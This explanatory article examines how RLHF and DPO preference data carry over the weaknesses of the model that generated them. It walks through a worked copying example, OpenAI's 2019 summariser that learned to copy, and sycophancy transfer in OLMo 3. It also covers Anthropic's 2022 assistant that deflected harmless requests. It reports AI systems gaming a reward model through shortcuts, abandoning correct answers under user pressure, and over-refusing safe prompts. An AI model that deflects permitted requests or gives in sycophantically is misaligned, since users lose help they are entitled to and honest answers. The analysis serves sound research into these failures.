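# Preference data that encodes the weaknesses of the model that generated it

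## How a model's weaknesses enter its preference data

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two answers to it and a label showing which answer a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid worker, a user or another language model. Developers use this data to tune language models after the initial training on large amounts of text, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good.

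The answers compared in preference data reflect the strengths and weaknesses the model had when it generated them. If the model paraphrases badly, its good summaries will mostly be the ones that copy from the source. If it often invents facts, its best replies to hard questions may be the ones that decline to answer. A preference learned from those comparisons favours copying or declining, and this can persist after the model has become good at paraphrasing and reliable on facts.

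### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train on comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and fit a model of human preferences to it. Finally, they optimise the language model against the preference model's scores.

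Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$, and software samples answers according to those probabilities. Two samples for one prompt therefore usually differ, and a labeler picks the better one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four samples at a time, so that they compared more answers for each prompt they read. Two is now the usual number. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of five or eight points, though training often reduces this rating to a win or loss.

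The outcome is a *preference pair*, and the model whose answers the labelers compared is the *generating model*. When the pairs are collected, the generating model is normally the current policy or a close relative of it, and practitioners then call the data *on-policy*. Training then changes the policy but not the pairs. Collection is also slow. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in the same textbook, describes a typical contract with a data vendor as about six weeks of weekly batches. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. A preference dataset describes differences among answers that the generating model gave.

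A *reward model* turns the pairs into a score for a single answer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and a lead of two points 88%. The difference in scores is the log-odds of winning, that is, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Developers then choose the reward model's parameters to minimise the average loss over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser:

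$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is large when the losing answer has the higher score and close to zero when the winning answer scores much higher. It doesn't depend on why an answer won, so using any feature of the text that helps predict the winner lowers the loss.

In the last step the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score:

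$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is partly meant to keep the policy producing the kinds of answers for which the reward model's scores are valid. The best policy under this combined objective is $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves but doesn't change the direction, so the answers that $r$ favours still become more common than they were in the starting model.

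*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how a reward model's scores lose accuracy when the policy changes so much that its answers no longer resemble those in the reward model's training data. The scores keep rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

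Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, leaves out the separate reward model. The formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers share a prompt, so the log-ratio can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

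Training on this loss needs only the stored pairs, not new samples from the policy. It still fits a reward to the pairs, but the reward is now implicit in the policy's probabilities. Learning anything that helps predict which response was preferred still lowers the loss.

### Three conditions and a worked example

An *attribute*, in what follows, is a feature of an answer that is easy to detect, such as its length, an emoji, a refusal or a sentence copied from the source. An attribute can mislead a later policy when three conditions hold together:

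- Among the generating model's answers, the attribute goes along with quality.
- The reward model detects the attribute more easily than it detects quality.
- The link between attribute and quality weakens or reverses as the policy improves.

Suppose a summariser either copies sentences from the source or paraphrases it. Copies are accurate 95% of the time. Paraphrases are accurate with probability $q$, which starts low and rises as the model improves. Each labeler sees one copy and one paraphrase. If only one is accurate, the labeler picks it. If both or neither are accurate, the labeler picks the paraphrase 70% of the time, because it usually reads better.

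A copy can win by being the only accurate summary, or by taking its 30% share of the pairs in which both are accurate or both inaccurate:

$$P(\text{copy wins}) = 0.95(1-q) + 0.30\,\big[0.95q + 0.05(1-q)\big] = 0.965 - 0.68q$$

For 10,000 pairs at an early stage ($q = 0.20$) and a late one ($q = 0.95$), the counts are:

| Accuracy of the two summaries | Early: pairs | Early: copy wins | Late: pairs | Late: copy wins |
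|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the copy is accurate | 7,600 | 7,600 | 475 | 475 |
| Only the paraphrase is accurate | 100 | 0 | 475 | 0 |
| Equal | 2,300 | 690 | 9,050 | 2,715 |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 8,290 | 10,000 | 3,190 |

A reward model that can distinguish a copy from a paraphrase, but not whether either is accurate, would learn a single number, the bonus for copying. The loss is minimised when this bonus equals the log-odds that a copy wins. Copies win with probability 0.829 on the early pairs, giving a bonus of +1.58, and with probability 0.319 on the late pairs, giving a bonus of −0.76. The sign changes at $q = 0.68$.

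A reward model that could detect both accuracy and copying would learn a different bonus for copying from the same labels. Its accuracy score would account for every pair in which only one summary is accurate, so the bonus for copying would depend only on the remaining pairs. Copies lose those pairs by 70 to 30 at every stage, which would give a bonus of −0.85 throughout. The early data therefore do contain the right rule about copying, in 2,300 of the 10,000 pairs, but a reward model that cannot detect accuracy loses it by averaging those pairs with the other 7,700.

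Suppose the developers keep the early reward model and train the late policy against it with $\beta = 0.5$, and that the policy copies in one summary out of ten before this training. The odds of copying then grow by a factor of $e^{1.58/0.5}$, about 23, by the formula for the best policy, and the share of copies rises from 10% to about 72%. With the bonus from the late pairs, the share would instead fall to about 2%. The late policy's paraphrases are as accurate as its copies, and labelers would choose the paraphrase in 68% of comparisons.

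Adding any number of pairs from the early model would leave the bonus for copying at +1.58. Pooling old and new pairs in equal numbers would lower the win rate of copying to 0.574 and the bonus only to +0.30. New pairs would have to make up about 65% of the pool before the bonus turned negative.

### Where the unwanted weight comes from

The reward model in the example is an extreme case because it cannot detect accuracy at all. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a less extreme case, where the model has access both to the features that determine quality and to "spurious" features that only correlate with them. The proofs cover log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, in a local regime where differences in reward stay small. Under these conditions, the DPO loss becomes a logistic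 regression on the differences between winner and loser, and its minimum has an explicit solution.

For one attribute $a$ and one measure of quality $c$, the solution gives the attribute this weight in the reward:

$$w_a = 2\,\frac{m_a - \dfrac{s_{ac}}{s_{cc}}\,m_c}{s_{aa} - \dfrac{s_{ac}^2}{s_{cc}}}$$

The terms $m_a$ and $m_c$ are the winner's average lead over the loser in the attribute and in quality. The terms $s_{aa}$ and $s_{cc}$ are the average squared differences in the attribute and in quality, and $s_{ac}$ is the average product of the two differences. Moya and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, the weight is non-zero if winners have more of the attribute on average ($m_a \neq 0$) or if differences in the attribute are correlated with differences in quality ($s_{ac} \neq 0$).

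The numerator is the attribute's lead among winners minus the lead explained by its correlation with quality. The two cancel if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula in quality alone and the model measures quality without error. Correlation with quality therefore doesn't give an attribute weight by itself. The attribute gets weight when an error in the model's measure of quality, or in the assumed formula for the labels, leaves variation in the labels that the attribute can predict. If the model has no measure of quality, the weight reduces to $2m_a/s_{aa}$. For the copying example, this gives +1.32 early and −0.72 late, close to the exact values of +1.58 and −0.76.

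The formula does not depend on the number of pairs, so more data from the same source only pins down the same weight more precisely. Moya and colleagues checked this with a small neural network and a test set in which they had reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language companion to their paper, reports that accuracy stayed near 25% (guessing would have scored 50%) as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

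They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating were among the features that determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and similar details had no effect on which was better, but had a 0.99 correlation with it in the training data. The trained model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the experimenters removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. The experiment is good evidence of how a reversal affects a model trained on correct labels. However, the original correlation was far higher than any in ordinary preference data, and the experimenters created the reversal directly, so they did not test whether improving a policy produces such reversals.

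The same group's remedy supports the diagnosis. They added *ties*, pairs of equally good options that differ in the spurious features, and labelled them at random. The spurious features don't predict the label on these pairs, so relying on them raises the loss. Accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64% to 87%, and accuracy on ordinary data stayed at 92%. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), picked the ties on which the trained model's implicit rewards differed most. On a variant of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 drawn at random. The results evidently depend a great deal on what the added pairs contrast. Somebody has to establish that the two options in a tie are equally good, and in these experiments the designers knew this by construction.

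How much a model relies on a feature also depends on how easily it can detect that feature, which the linear theory leaves out. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built classification tasks with two hidden features and varied how reliably each indicated the right label and how easily a network could extract it from the input. One feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time, and the other 85%. When the experimenters amplified the less reliable feature in the input by a factor of 64, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it.

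Those networks classified synthetic vectors and images, so applying the findings to reward models is an analogy, but a fairly close one, because a reward model is a deep non-linear network that learns to classify pairs. Detecting an inaccurate paraphrase requires understanding both texts, while detecting a copied sentence requires only matching two strings. The reward model also tends to share the generating model's limits, since developers often build one from the other, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A language model too weak to paraphrase accurately is probably not good at detecting inaccurate paraphrases either.

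*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a realistic training pipeline, that of the openly documented language model OLMo 3. When a user objected to a correct answer, OLMo 3 gave it up 12% of the time before the DPO stage and 32% after it. In about half of the DPO pairs, a large model wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while swapping the chosen and rejected answers produced a rate of 0.6%. Blank and colleagues found no pair that showed a model giving in to a user, and only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, so the trait passed to the new model through pairs that each looked harmless. Unlike in the copying example, two models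 of unequal strength generated the answers, and the unwanted trait belonged to the stronger one. The result is evidence about how such traits get in, but not about what happens to them as a policy improves.

### Correct labels, wrong rule

If the same labelers saw the 10,000 early pairs from the copying example again years later, they would still pick the copy in the 7,600 pairs where only the copy is accurate. They would be right, because the policy's later progress doesn't change which of two old summaries was accurate. But the generalisation from many such pairs, that copies are better, was a fair description of the early model's output and is false of the late model's.

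*Stale preference data* here means pairs that no longer teach the reward model the right distinctions for the current policy's answers. Staleness depends on the reward model and the policy as well as the pairs, so inspecting the pairs one by one will not reveal it. The same early pairs would serve the late policy well if the reward model could detect accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues show that unless a reward model is flexible enough to match human judgement exactly, its best fit depends on which policy produced the answers, even with unlimited data.

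Overoptimisation overlaps with this problem but is broader. A strongly optimised policy may find odd answers that nobody compared and that the reward model scores highly more or less by accident. A stale rule can fail on ordinary answers after very little optimisation.

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on pairs held back from training. If the same model generated those pairs, the check will miss the problem because the rule works on them too. In the example, "copies are better" predicts 83% of early labels correctly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a similar failure in simulated control tasks, where reward models with high accuracy on held-out pairs still ranked a poor policy above an expert one.

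### Noise, raters' biases and missing examples

Preference data have other faults that can look similar from outside and call for different repairs.

Labelers disagree, and some labels are mistaken. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their own choices among four options, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and they agreed with the hired labelers less often than that. Random errors weaken a pattern in the labels, but they reverse it only if more than half of the labels are wrong. If 10% of the early labels in the copying example were flipped at random, copies would win 76% of the time instead of 83%, and the bonus would drop from +1.58 to +1.17.

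Raters are biased when their judgements consistently depart from quality. Lambert lists several such biases, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. These biases make the labels on individual pairs wrong by the standard the developers care about, and a more careful judge would change them. Collecting new answers from a better policy doesn't help if the same people judge them in the same way. The companion piece on tie training makes the same distinction, between misspecified rewards and a model that generalises badly from correct ones. Real datasets often contain both problems. A rater who prefers copied text and one who rewards accuracy can produce much the same early data, and telling them apart requires pairs of equally accurate answers.

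The dataset may also contain too few good answers of some kind for any reward model to learn their value. This can happen when the generating model almost never produces an accurate paraphrase, and a large enough sample from the same model would eventually supply the missing cases. In the copying example, the early data already include 2,000 accurate paraphrases, so scarcity is not the problem. A million early pairs would include 200,000 of them, but a reward model that could not detect accuracy would still assign copying a bonus of +1.58.

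## The 2019 OpenAI summariser that learned to copy

The invented copying example is based on a real case from 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues tuned a summariser on human choices and it ended up copying most of its sentences from the source. The summariser was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It wrote summaries of up to 75 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for texts from two datasets. CNN/Daily Mail contains news articles, and TL;DR contains Reddit posts and is named after the label ("too long; didn't read") that users put on summaries of their own posts. Each text comes with a human-written *reference summary*.

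For each dataset, the main model learned from 60,000 labels, each recording which of four summaries a freelancer thought was best. Under the written instructions, a good summary was useful, made sense by itself, and stated the important points accurately. A summary was bad if it included information missing from the source, but no instruction discouraged copying.

Ziegler and colleagues compared this tuned model with the untuned GPT-2 and with a *supervised* model, which learned to imitate the reference summaries. A fourth model began as the supervised one and then went through preference tuning as well. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries per model and dataset, and counted a summary as accurate only if the source supported everything in it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post on the same work, adds how many sentences were new, which gives the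 share copied word for word:

| Model | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4% | 8% |
| Tuned on preferences | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 71% | 98% |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 3% | 16% |
| Supervised, then tuned | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 6% | 30% |

With only thirty summaries, the gap between 8 and 11 could easily be chance, but 26 is far too many to explain that way. The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that didn't belong together.

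The tuned model copied selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles, but almost never when the source opened with a greeting or similar preamble. The untuned model skipped preambles too, so Ziegler and colleagues could not show that the reward model had learned anything beyond rewarding copying.

### Accuracy or a shortcut

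The first explanation in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The untuned model sometimes copied, and its copies were accurate. Labelers told to penalise inaccuracy picked them, so training made copying more common. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for those early copies, but the explanation is plausible because the untuned model was accurate about a fifth of the time and a copied sentence is usually true.

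Even a habit this rare could take over. If every summary were one sentence and the four samples were independent, about 14% of the first Reddit comparisons and 29% of the first news comparisons would have included a copy, which is enough for a reward model to learn from. The bonus for copying did not have to be large, because the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak ($\beta = 0.03$ for Reddit and 0.1 for news). Under the formula for the best policy, and again treating a summary as one sentence, a bonus of about 0.12 standard deviations of the reward on Reddit and 0.6 on news would raise copying to the observed shares. Real training runs fall short of the best policy, so the actual bonuses were probably larger.

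Other work from the period found the same link between copying and accuracy. *FEQA* (2020) reports that models made factual errors more often in summary sentences that overlapped less with the source. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that, across a range of summarisation models, those that took more of their words from the source scored higher on automatic measures of faithfulness. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) points out, however, that even summaries made of extracted text can change the meaning of the source.

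The second explanation is that labelers in a hurry can follow the rule that OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it," because checking that a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than verifying a paraphrase. Both explanations predict that labelers will prefer copies to bad paraphrases, but they differ on whether labelers will also prefer copies to accurate paraphrases. Ziegler and colleagues made roughly this comparison when they asked labelers to choose between the reference summary and the first three sentences of the source. Labelers chose the first three sentences for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The researchers disagreed, and considered the reference summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. A concern for accuracy alone would not produce such lopsided results.

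The agreement rates also suggest that labelers may have taken a shortcut. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries from the untuned model, two labelers agreed 46% of the time, while a labeler and a researcher agreed 38% of the time. On a separate task, judging how cheerful a text was, two labelers agreed 38% of the time, and a labeler and a researcher 44%. The Reddit pattern could arise if labelers shared a rule that the researchers didn't use, but the margins of error (2 points for the labelers, 5 for the researchers) are too wide to confirm this.

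The evidence of a shortcut has since become weaker for the news articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with much more carefully trained labelers, who also preferred the first three sentences. The researchers checked 143 of the judgements and found 20 in which the first three sentences had won by a wide margin. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The reference summaries were "highlights" that news sites had written for readers who could already see the headline, and the labelers were right to mark them down. On Reddit, however, simple extracts did poorly with the better-trained labelers, so the 97% from 2019 is hard to explain without a shortcut.

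Both explanations are probably correct. Copying was at first more accurate, and labelers then rewarded it even where it wasn't. Neither explains why the model that began from supervised training copied so little. Before preference tuning, it copied about as often as the untuned model on Reddit and twice as often on news. Its news summaries were already fairly accurate, so copying could improve them less, but on Reddit it was accurate only 8 times out of 30. Labelers preferred the heavy copier to it in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons. Copying more would apparently have earned it higher rewards, but training from that starting point didn't lead it to do so. What a policy learns from preference data therefore depends on where it starts as well as on the labels.

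### Why fresh labels did not stop the copying

For their main models, Ziegler and colleagues first collected labels on the untuned model's summaries, then kept sending labelers new summaries from the policy as it changed. They refitted the reward model 19 times during training, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. As a control, they trained other models on 60,000 labels, all on the untuned model's summaries.

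Labelers preferred the models with refreshed labels in 64% of Reddit comparisons and 65% of news comparisons, according to the paper's results table. Its introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too large to be sampling error alone with 1,024 posts per comparison.

Both figures are better with refreshing, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers did only one training run per setting, and results varied a lot between runs. On Reddit, a model with 30,000 labels beat the model with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons. Refreshing raised ROUGE, an automatic score for overlap with the reference summary, by three points on news and hardly at all on Reddit, and the researchers warn that the news gap may be largely noise. The judges also came from the same pool of labelers who had supplied the training data, so a shared shortcut would have affected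 the evaluation too. The best evidence may be that the researchers read the summaries themselves and found that the models without refreshed labels were often inaccurate.

Refreshing made almost no difference on two other tasks, in which the model continued a passage from a book either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. With 5,000 labels each, the models with and without refreshed labels split the cheerfulness comparisons 50 to 50 and the description comparisons 52 to 48. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data, since a language model can learn to recognise sentiment from a few labels. Using 20,000 labels did barely better than using 5,000. Another likely reason is that in these tasks the reward model detects the quality the labelers want, whereas copying is only a stand-in for accuracy. Cheerful wording makes a continuation cheerful whether a weak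 or a strong model wrote it, so a rule learned from early samples stays correct.

Although refreshed labels helped with summaries, the models still copied, mainly because they never learned to paraphrase accurately. Even after both supervised training and preference tuning, only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. Labellers giving new labels could not favour good paraphrases over copies when they saw so few good ones. A labeller using a shortcut would also have applied it to every new batch.

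The new comparisons also became less informative about copying as the policy changed. Once a policy copies 98% of its sentences, four one-sentence samples will include a sentence in its own words only about 8% of the time. From the other 92% of comparisons, the reward model can learn which sentence to copy, but not whether to copy. To track progress, the researchers also had some comparisons mix two summaries from the current policy with two from the untuned model, and they added these to the training data. These comparisons further favoured copying, because they set copies against the untuned model's paraphrases, most of which were inaccurate.

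The 2019 models therefore show how a weakness gets into preference data, but they don't show the data becoming outdated. The final policy had not become better at paraphrasing, so copying was still the better choice.

Continuous collection also caused practical problems. OpenAI needed each label back within about 30 minutes, and a bug in sampling, reward modelling or policy training could break the whole run. By the time Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, had identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. Scale tested workers with hidden questions built from the untuned model's summaries, but these became distinguishable from the real questions as the policy moved away from that model. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches. Workers would label a large set of samples,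 and developers would fit the reward model, train the policy against it while keeping it fixed, and then sample the next batch from the new policy. Labelling could then be slower, which leaves time to check the work, and developers could debug each stage separately.

### The 2020 follow-up

Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches and made many other changes. Their models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and preference tuning began from a model that had already learned to imitate Reddit summaries. OpenAI's post on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, describes about 80 contractors who were paid by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. The researchers trained them, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their choices. Before seeing the Reddit post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which forced them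 to read the summary for its content first. When choosing between two summaries, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The sampling also changed, with each batch drawing on several policies, old and new, and on the reference summaries. In the final set of about 65,000 pairs, roughly 44% compared a model's summary with a human-written one. Those pairs provided a steady supply of summaries in someone's own words, regardless of how well the current policy could paraphrase, which the 2019 training data had lacked.

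Copying fell in the work of Stiennon and colleagues, who measured it as the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also appear, in the same order, in the post. The figure was between 61% and 76% for untuned models, 49% for supervised models of both sizes, and 53% and 46% for the smaller and larger models after preference tuning. These figures aren't comparable with the whole-sentence shares from 2019, but a model that copied 71% of its sentences outright would score far higher than 46%. The cause of the drop is harder to establish because the model, its starting point, the labelers and the sampling all changed at once. The starting point may explain much of the drop, since the 2019 model that began from supervised training also copied little.

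The follow-up also has some of the most direct evidence on whether the link between copying and quality weakens as a model improves. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of Reddit summaries that one model had generated and measured how often a simple rule, such as "pick the summary with more copying", chose the same one as a labeler:

| Rule or judge | Pairs from 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from 6.7B preference-tuned model |
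|---|---|---|---|
| More copying | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Higher ROUGE score | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Greater length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |

A rule with no connection to the labels would score 50%. Copying predicted the labels modestly for the weakest model's summaries, at 58.0%, and only slightly better than chance for the strongest model's, at 52.7%. The drop is a little over twice its standard error. Some of it may reflect harder choices, since labelers also agreed with one another less often on the strongest model's pairs, although length still predicted the labels about as well.

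On the weakest model's pairs, the researchers chose the summary with more copying 62% of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points. They were presumably not using a shortcut, so this supports the view that copying goes along with quality when a model paraphrases poorly. The 6.7B reward model scored the summary with more copying higher in 53% of the strongest model's pairs, almost exactly the labelers' rate. Its training data included thousands of pairs from older, weaker models, but it had no lasting preference for copying. The reference summaries and newer samples in its data may have prevented one, or the model may have been large enough to judge accuracy better.

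Comparisons across batches like these are meaningful only if the labelers' standards stay the same. In 2019, an early version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and the ratings drifted during training as labelers adjusted to the changing policy's output. Choosing between summaries avoids that problem, but labelers can still change their criteria as they gain experience or as new people join. Stiennon and colleagues therefore included the same control in most batches, a comparison between summaries from a fixed supervised model and the reference summaries. Neither side of the control improves over time, so a change in how often labelers prefer one to the other suggests a change in the labelers. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise. A labeler who always favoured copies would also produce a steady rate, so the control cannot detect a bias that was there from the start. The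 researchers had to check for that by comparing the labelers' choices with their own.

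## The 2022 Anthropic assistant that learned to deflect

Copying had two likely sources, a model that paraphrased badly and labelers who took a shortcut. A similar pair of explanations fits a chat assistant that the AI company Anthropic trained in 2022 to be both helpful and harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that many early versions gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

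Crowdworkers produced the training data by chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model. At each turn they saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (*red-teaming*), such as toxic language or help with a crime, and picked the more harmful reply. The reward model then learned to score the other reply higher.

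Anthropic collected 42,000 red-teaming comparisons from its first model, which had learned to behave like an assistant from sample dialogues, and only 2,000 from a later system. When it began collecting new comparisons every week, it gathered 22,000 on helpfulness and none on red-teaming. Nearly everything the reward model learned about harmful requests therefore came from the first model's replies.

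### Why refusing scored so well

A policy can probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and giving a reply like "I can't answer that". Being helpful takes many more skills. Bai and colleagues found that the policy's harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of the scores for the red-teaming data, while its helpfulness scores stayed within the normal range for the helpfulness data. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The penalty for moving away from the starting model did little to prevent this, because it typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, and a response with a 0.1-point lead would win only 52.5% of comparisons.

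Heavy optimisation was probably not the only cause of the deflection. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic paper, covers models that used *rejection sampling*, where a reward model selects the best of several samples without further training of the policy. These models were particularly hard to provoke, and the researchers had the impression that they stayed harmless by being evasive. If so, evasive replies were already among the ordinary samples, and the reward model scored them highly.

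Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful, and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, rather than just refuse. They called such a model a "hostage negotiator." More red-teaming data of the same kind would not have produced one, because a flat refusal is hard to beat when responses are judged only by how harmful they are.

The researchers attribute the deflection to their decision to have workers pick the more harmful reply. With only two options, picking the worse one also identifies the better one, so a single comparison loses no information. But the conversation then continued from the worse reply. By the second or third turn the assistant had often misbehaved already, and the data contained few examples of skilled replies to a persistent user.

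Workers who judged only harm also had no reason to prefer an explanation to a flat refusal, since both are harmless. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which a worker expressed only the weakest preference, so many comparisons between an explanation and a refusal were probably never used to train the reward model.

A separate experiment shows how strongly the helpfulness and red-teaming data conflicted. The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of the two, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons and changing the proportions in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind scored far below chance on the other, so they had learned rules that were consistently wrong there. Those trained only on red-teaming data presumably learned something like "the less forthcoming reply is better", which is usually wrong for a question about cooking.

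Reward models trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming data did well on both, perhaps by first recognising the type of request and then applying the matching rule. Larger models did this more easily. Giving the red-teaming loss ten times its normal weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest. The early assistant may have misjudged which requests were which type, and treated an unhappy user like an attacker. The worse-than-chance result comes from changing the requests, not from improving the policy, so it doesn't show that preferences become stale.

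### The labelling question or the model's weakness

The assistant may have learned to deflect because of the workers' instructions, or because the generating model was bad at declining, so that its least harmful replies were mostly ones that failed to engage. Only the second cause would make this a case like copying, in which a weakness of the generating model gets into the preferences.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, checked what the preferred replies looked like. They read about 4,200 conversations from the released red-teaming data, a tenth of the total, and classified the replies that counted as more harmless:

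| Type of preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Declines for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Harmless only because the model failed, for example by misunderstanding or repeating the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

The generating model declined requests badly most of the time. It did produce some good replies (11.8% of 42,000, or about 5,000), but failures outnumbered them by almost four to one. The audit covered only the preferred replies, and one person judged each conversation. The collection method may also have made the model look worse than it was, because workers kept choosing the more harmful branch and language models tend to continue in the style of the conversation so far.

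Chehbouni and colleagues then used DPO to train three older models, with roughly 0.8 to 2.8 billion parameters, on the same data. They tested them on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Models trained only on the helpfulness data refused about 0.1% of the safe prompts, while those also trained on the red-teaming data refused 16% to 34%.

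Many of these refusals looked like the failures in the data. One model used the word "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after helpfulness training alone, and often apologised for not understanding the question. The software that counted refusals searched for phrases like "I'm sorry", so it could not distinguish caution from confusion. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn a generating model's failures from preference data. These policies were much smaller than the generating model, so the experiment does not show what would happen to a stronger policy.

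The labelling question still looks like the more important cause of the evasive refusals. If Anthropic had kept the question but used a model that declined skilfully, workers judging only harm would still have had no reason to prefer its explanations to "I can't answer that". A new question would have helped even with the old model, at least in pairs that included a good explanation. The weak model probably made the problem worse by rarely producing one.

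### New instructions and better refusals

The first fix was to train the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Bai and colleagues say this partly solved the problem, but when they asked a later version who the most beautiful person is, it still replied that it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on such matters. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply during red-teaming. When they had earlier asked workers to choose the least harmful reply, the workers made errors because they found it confusing to reward good behaviour while trying to provoke bad behaviour.

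In December 2022 many of the same researchers published a method that replaced the workers' harmlessness labels in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They started with a model trained only to be helpful and had it answer red-teaming prompts, criticise its answers according to written principles, and rewrite them. They then trained another model on the rewritten answers and sampled new pairs of replies from it, and a language model picked the less harmful reply in each pair. This produced 182,831 comparisons, and the final assistant was "virtually never evasive".

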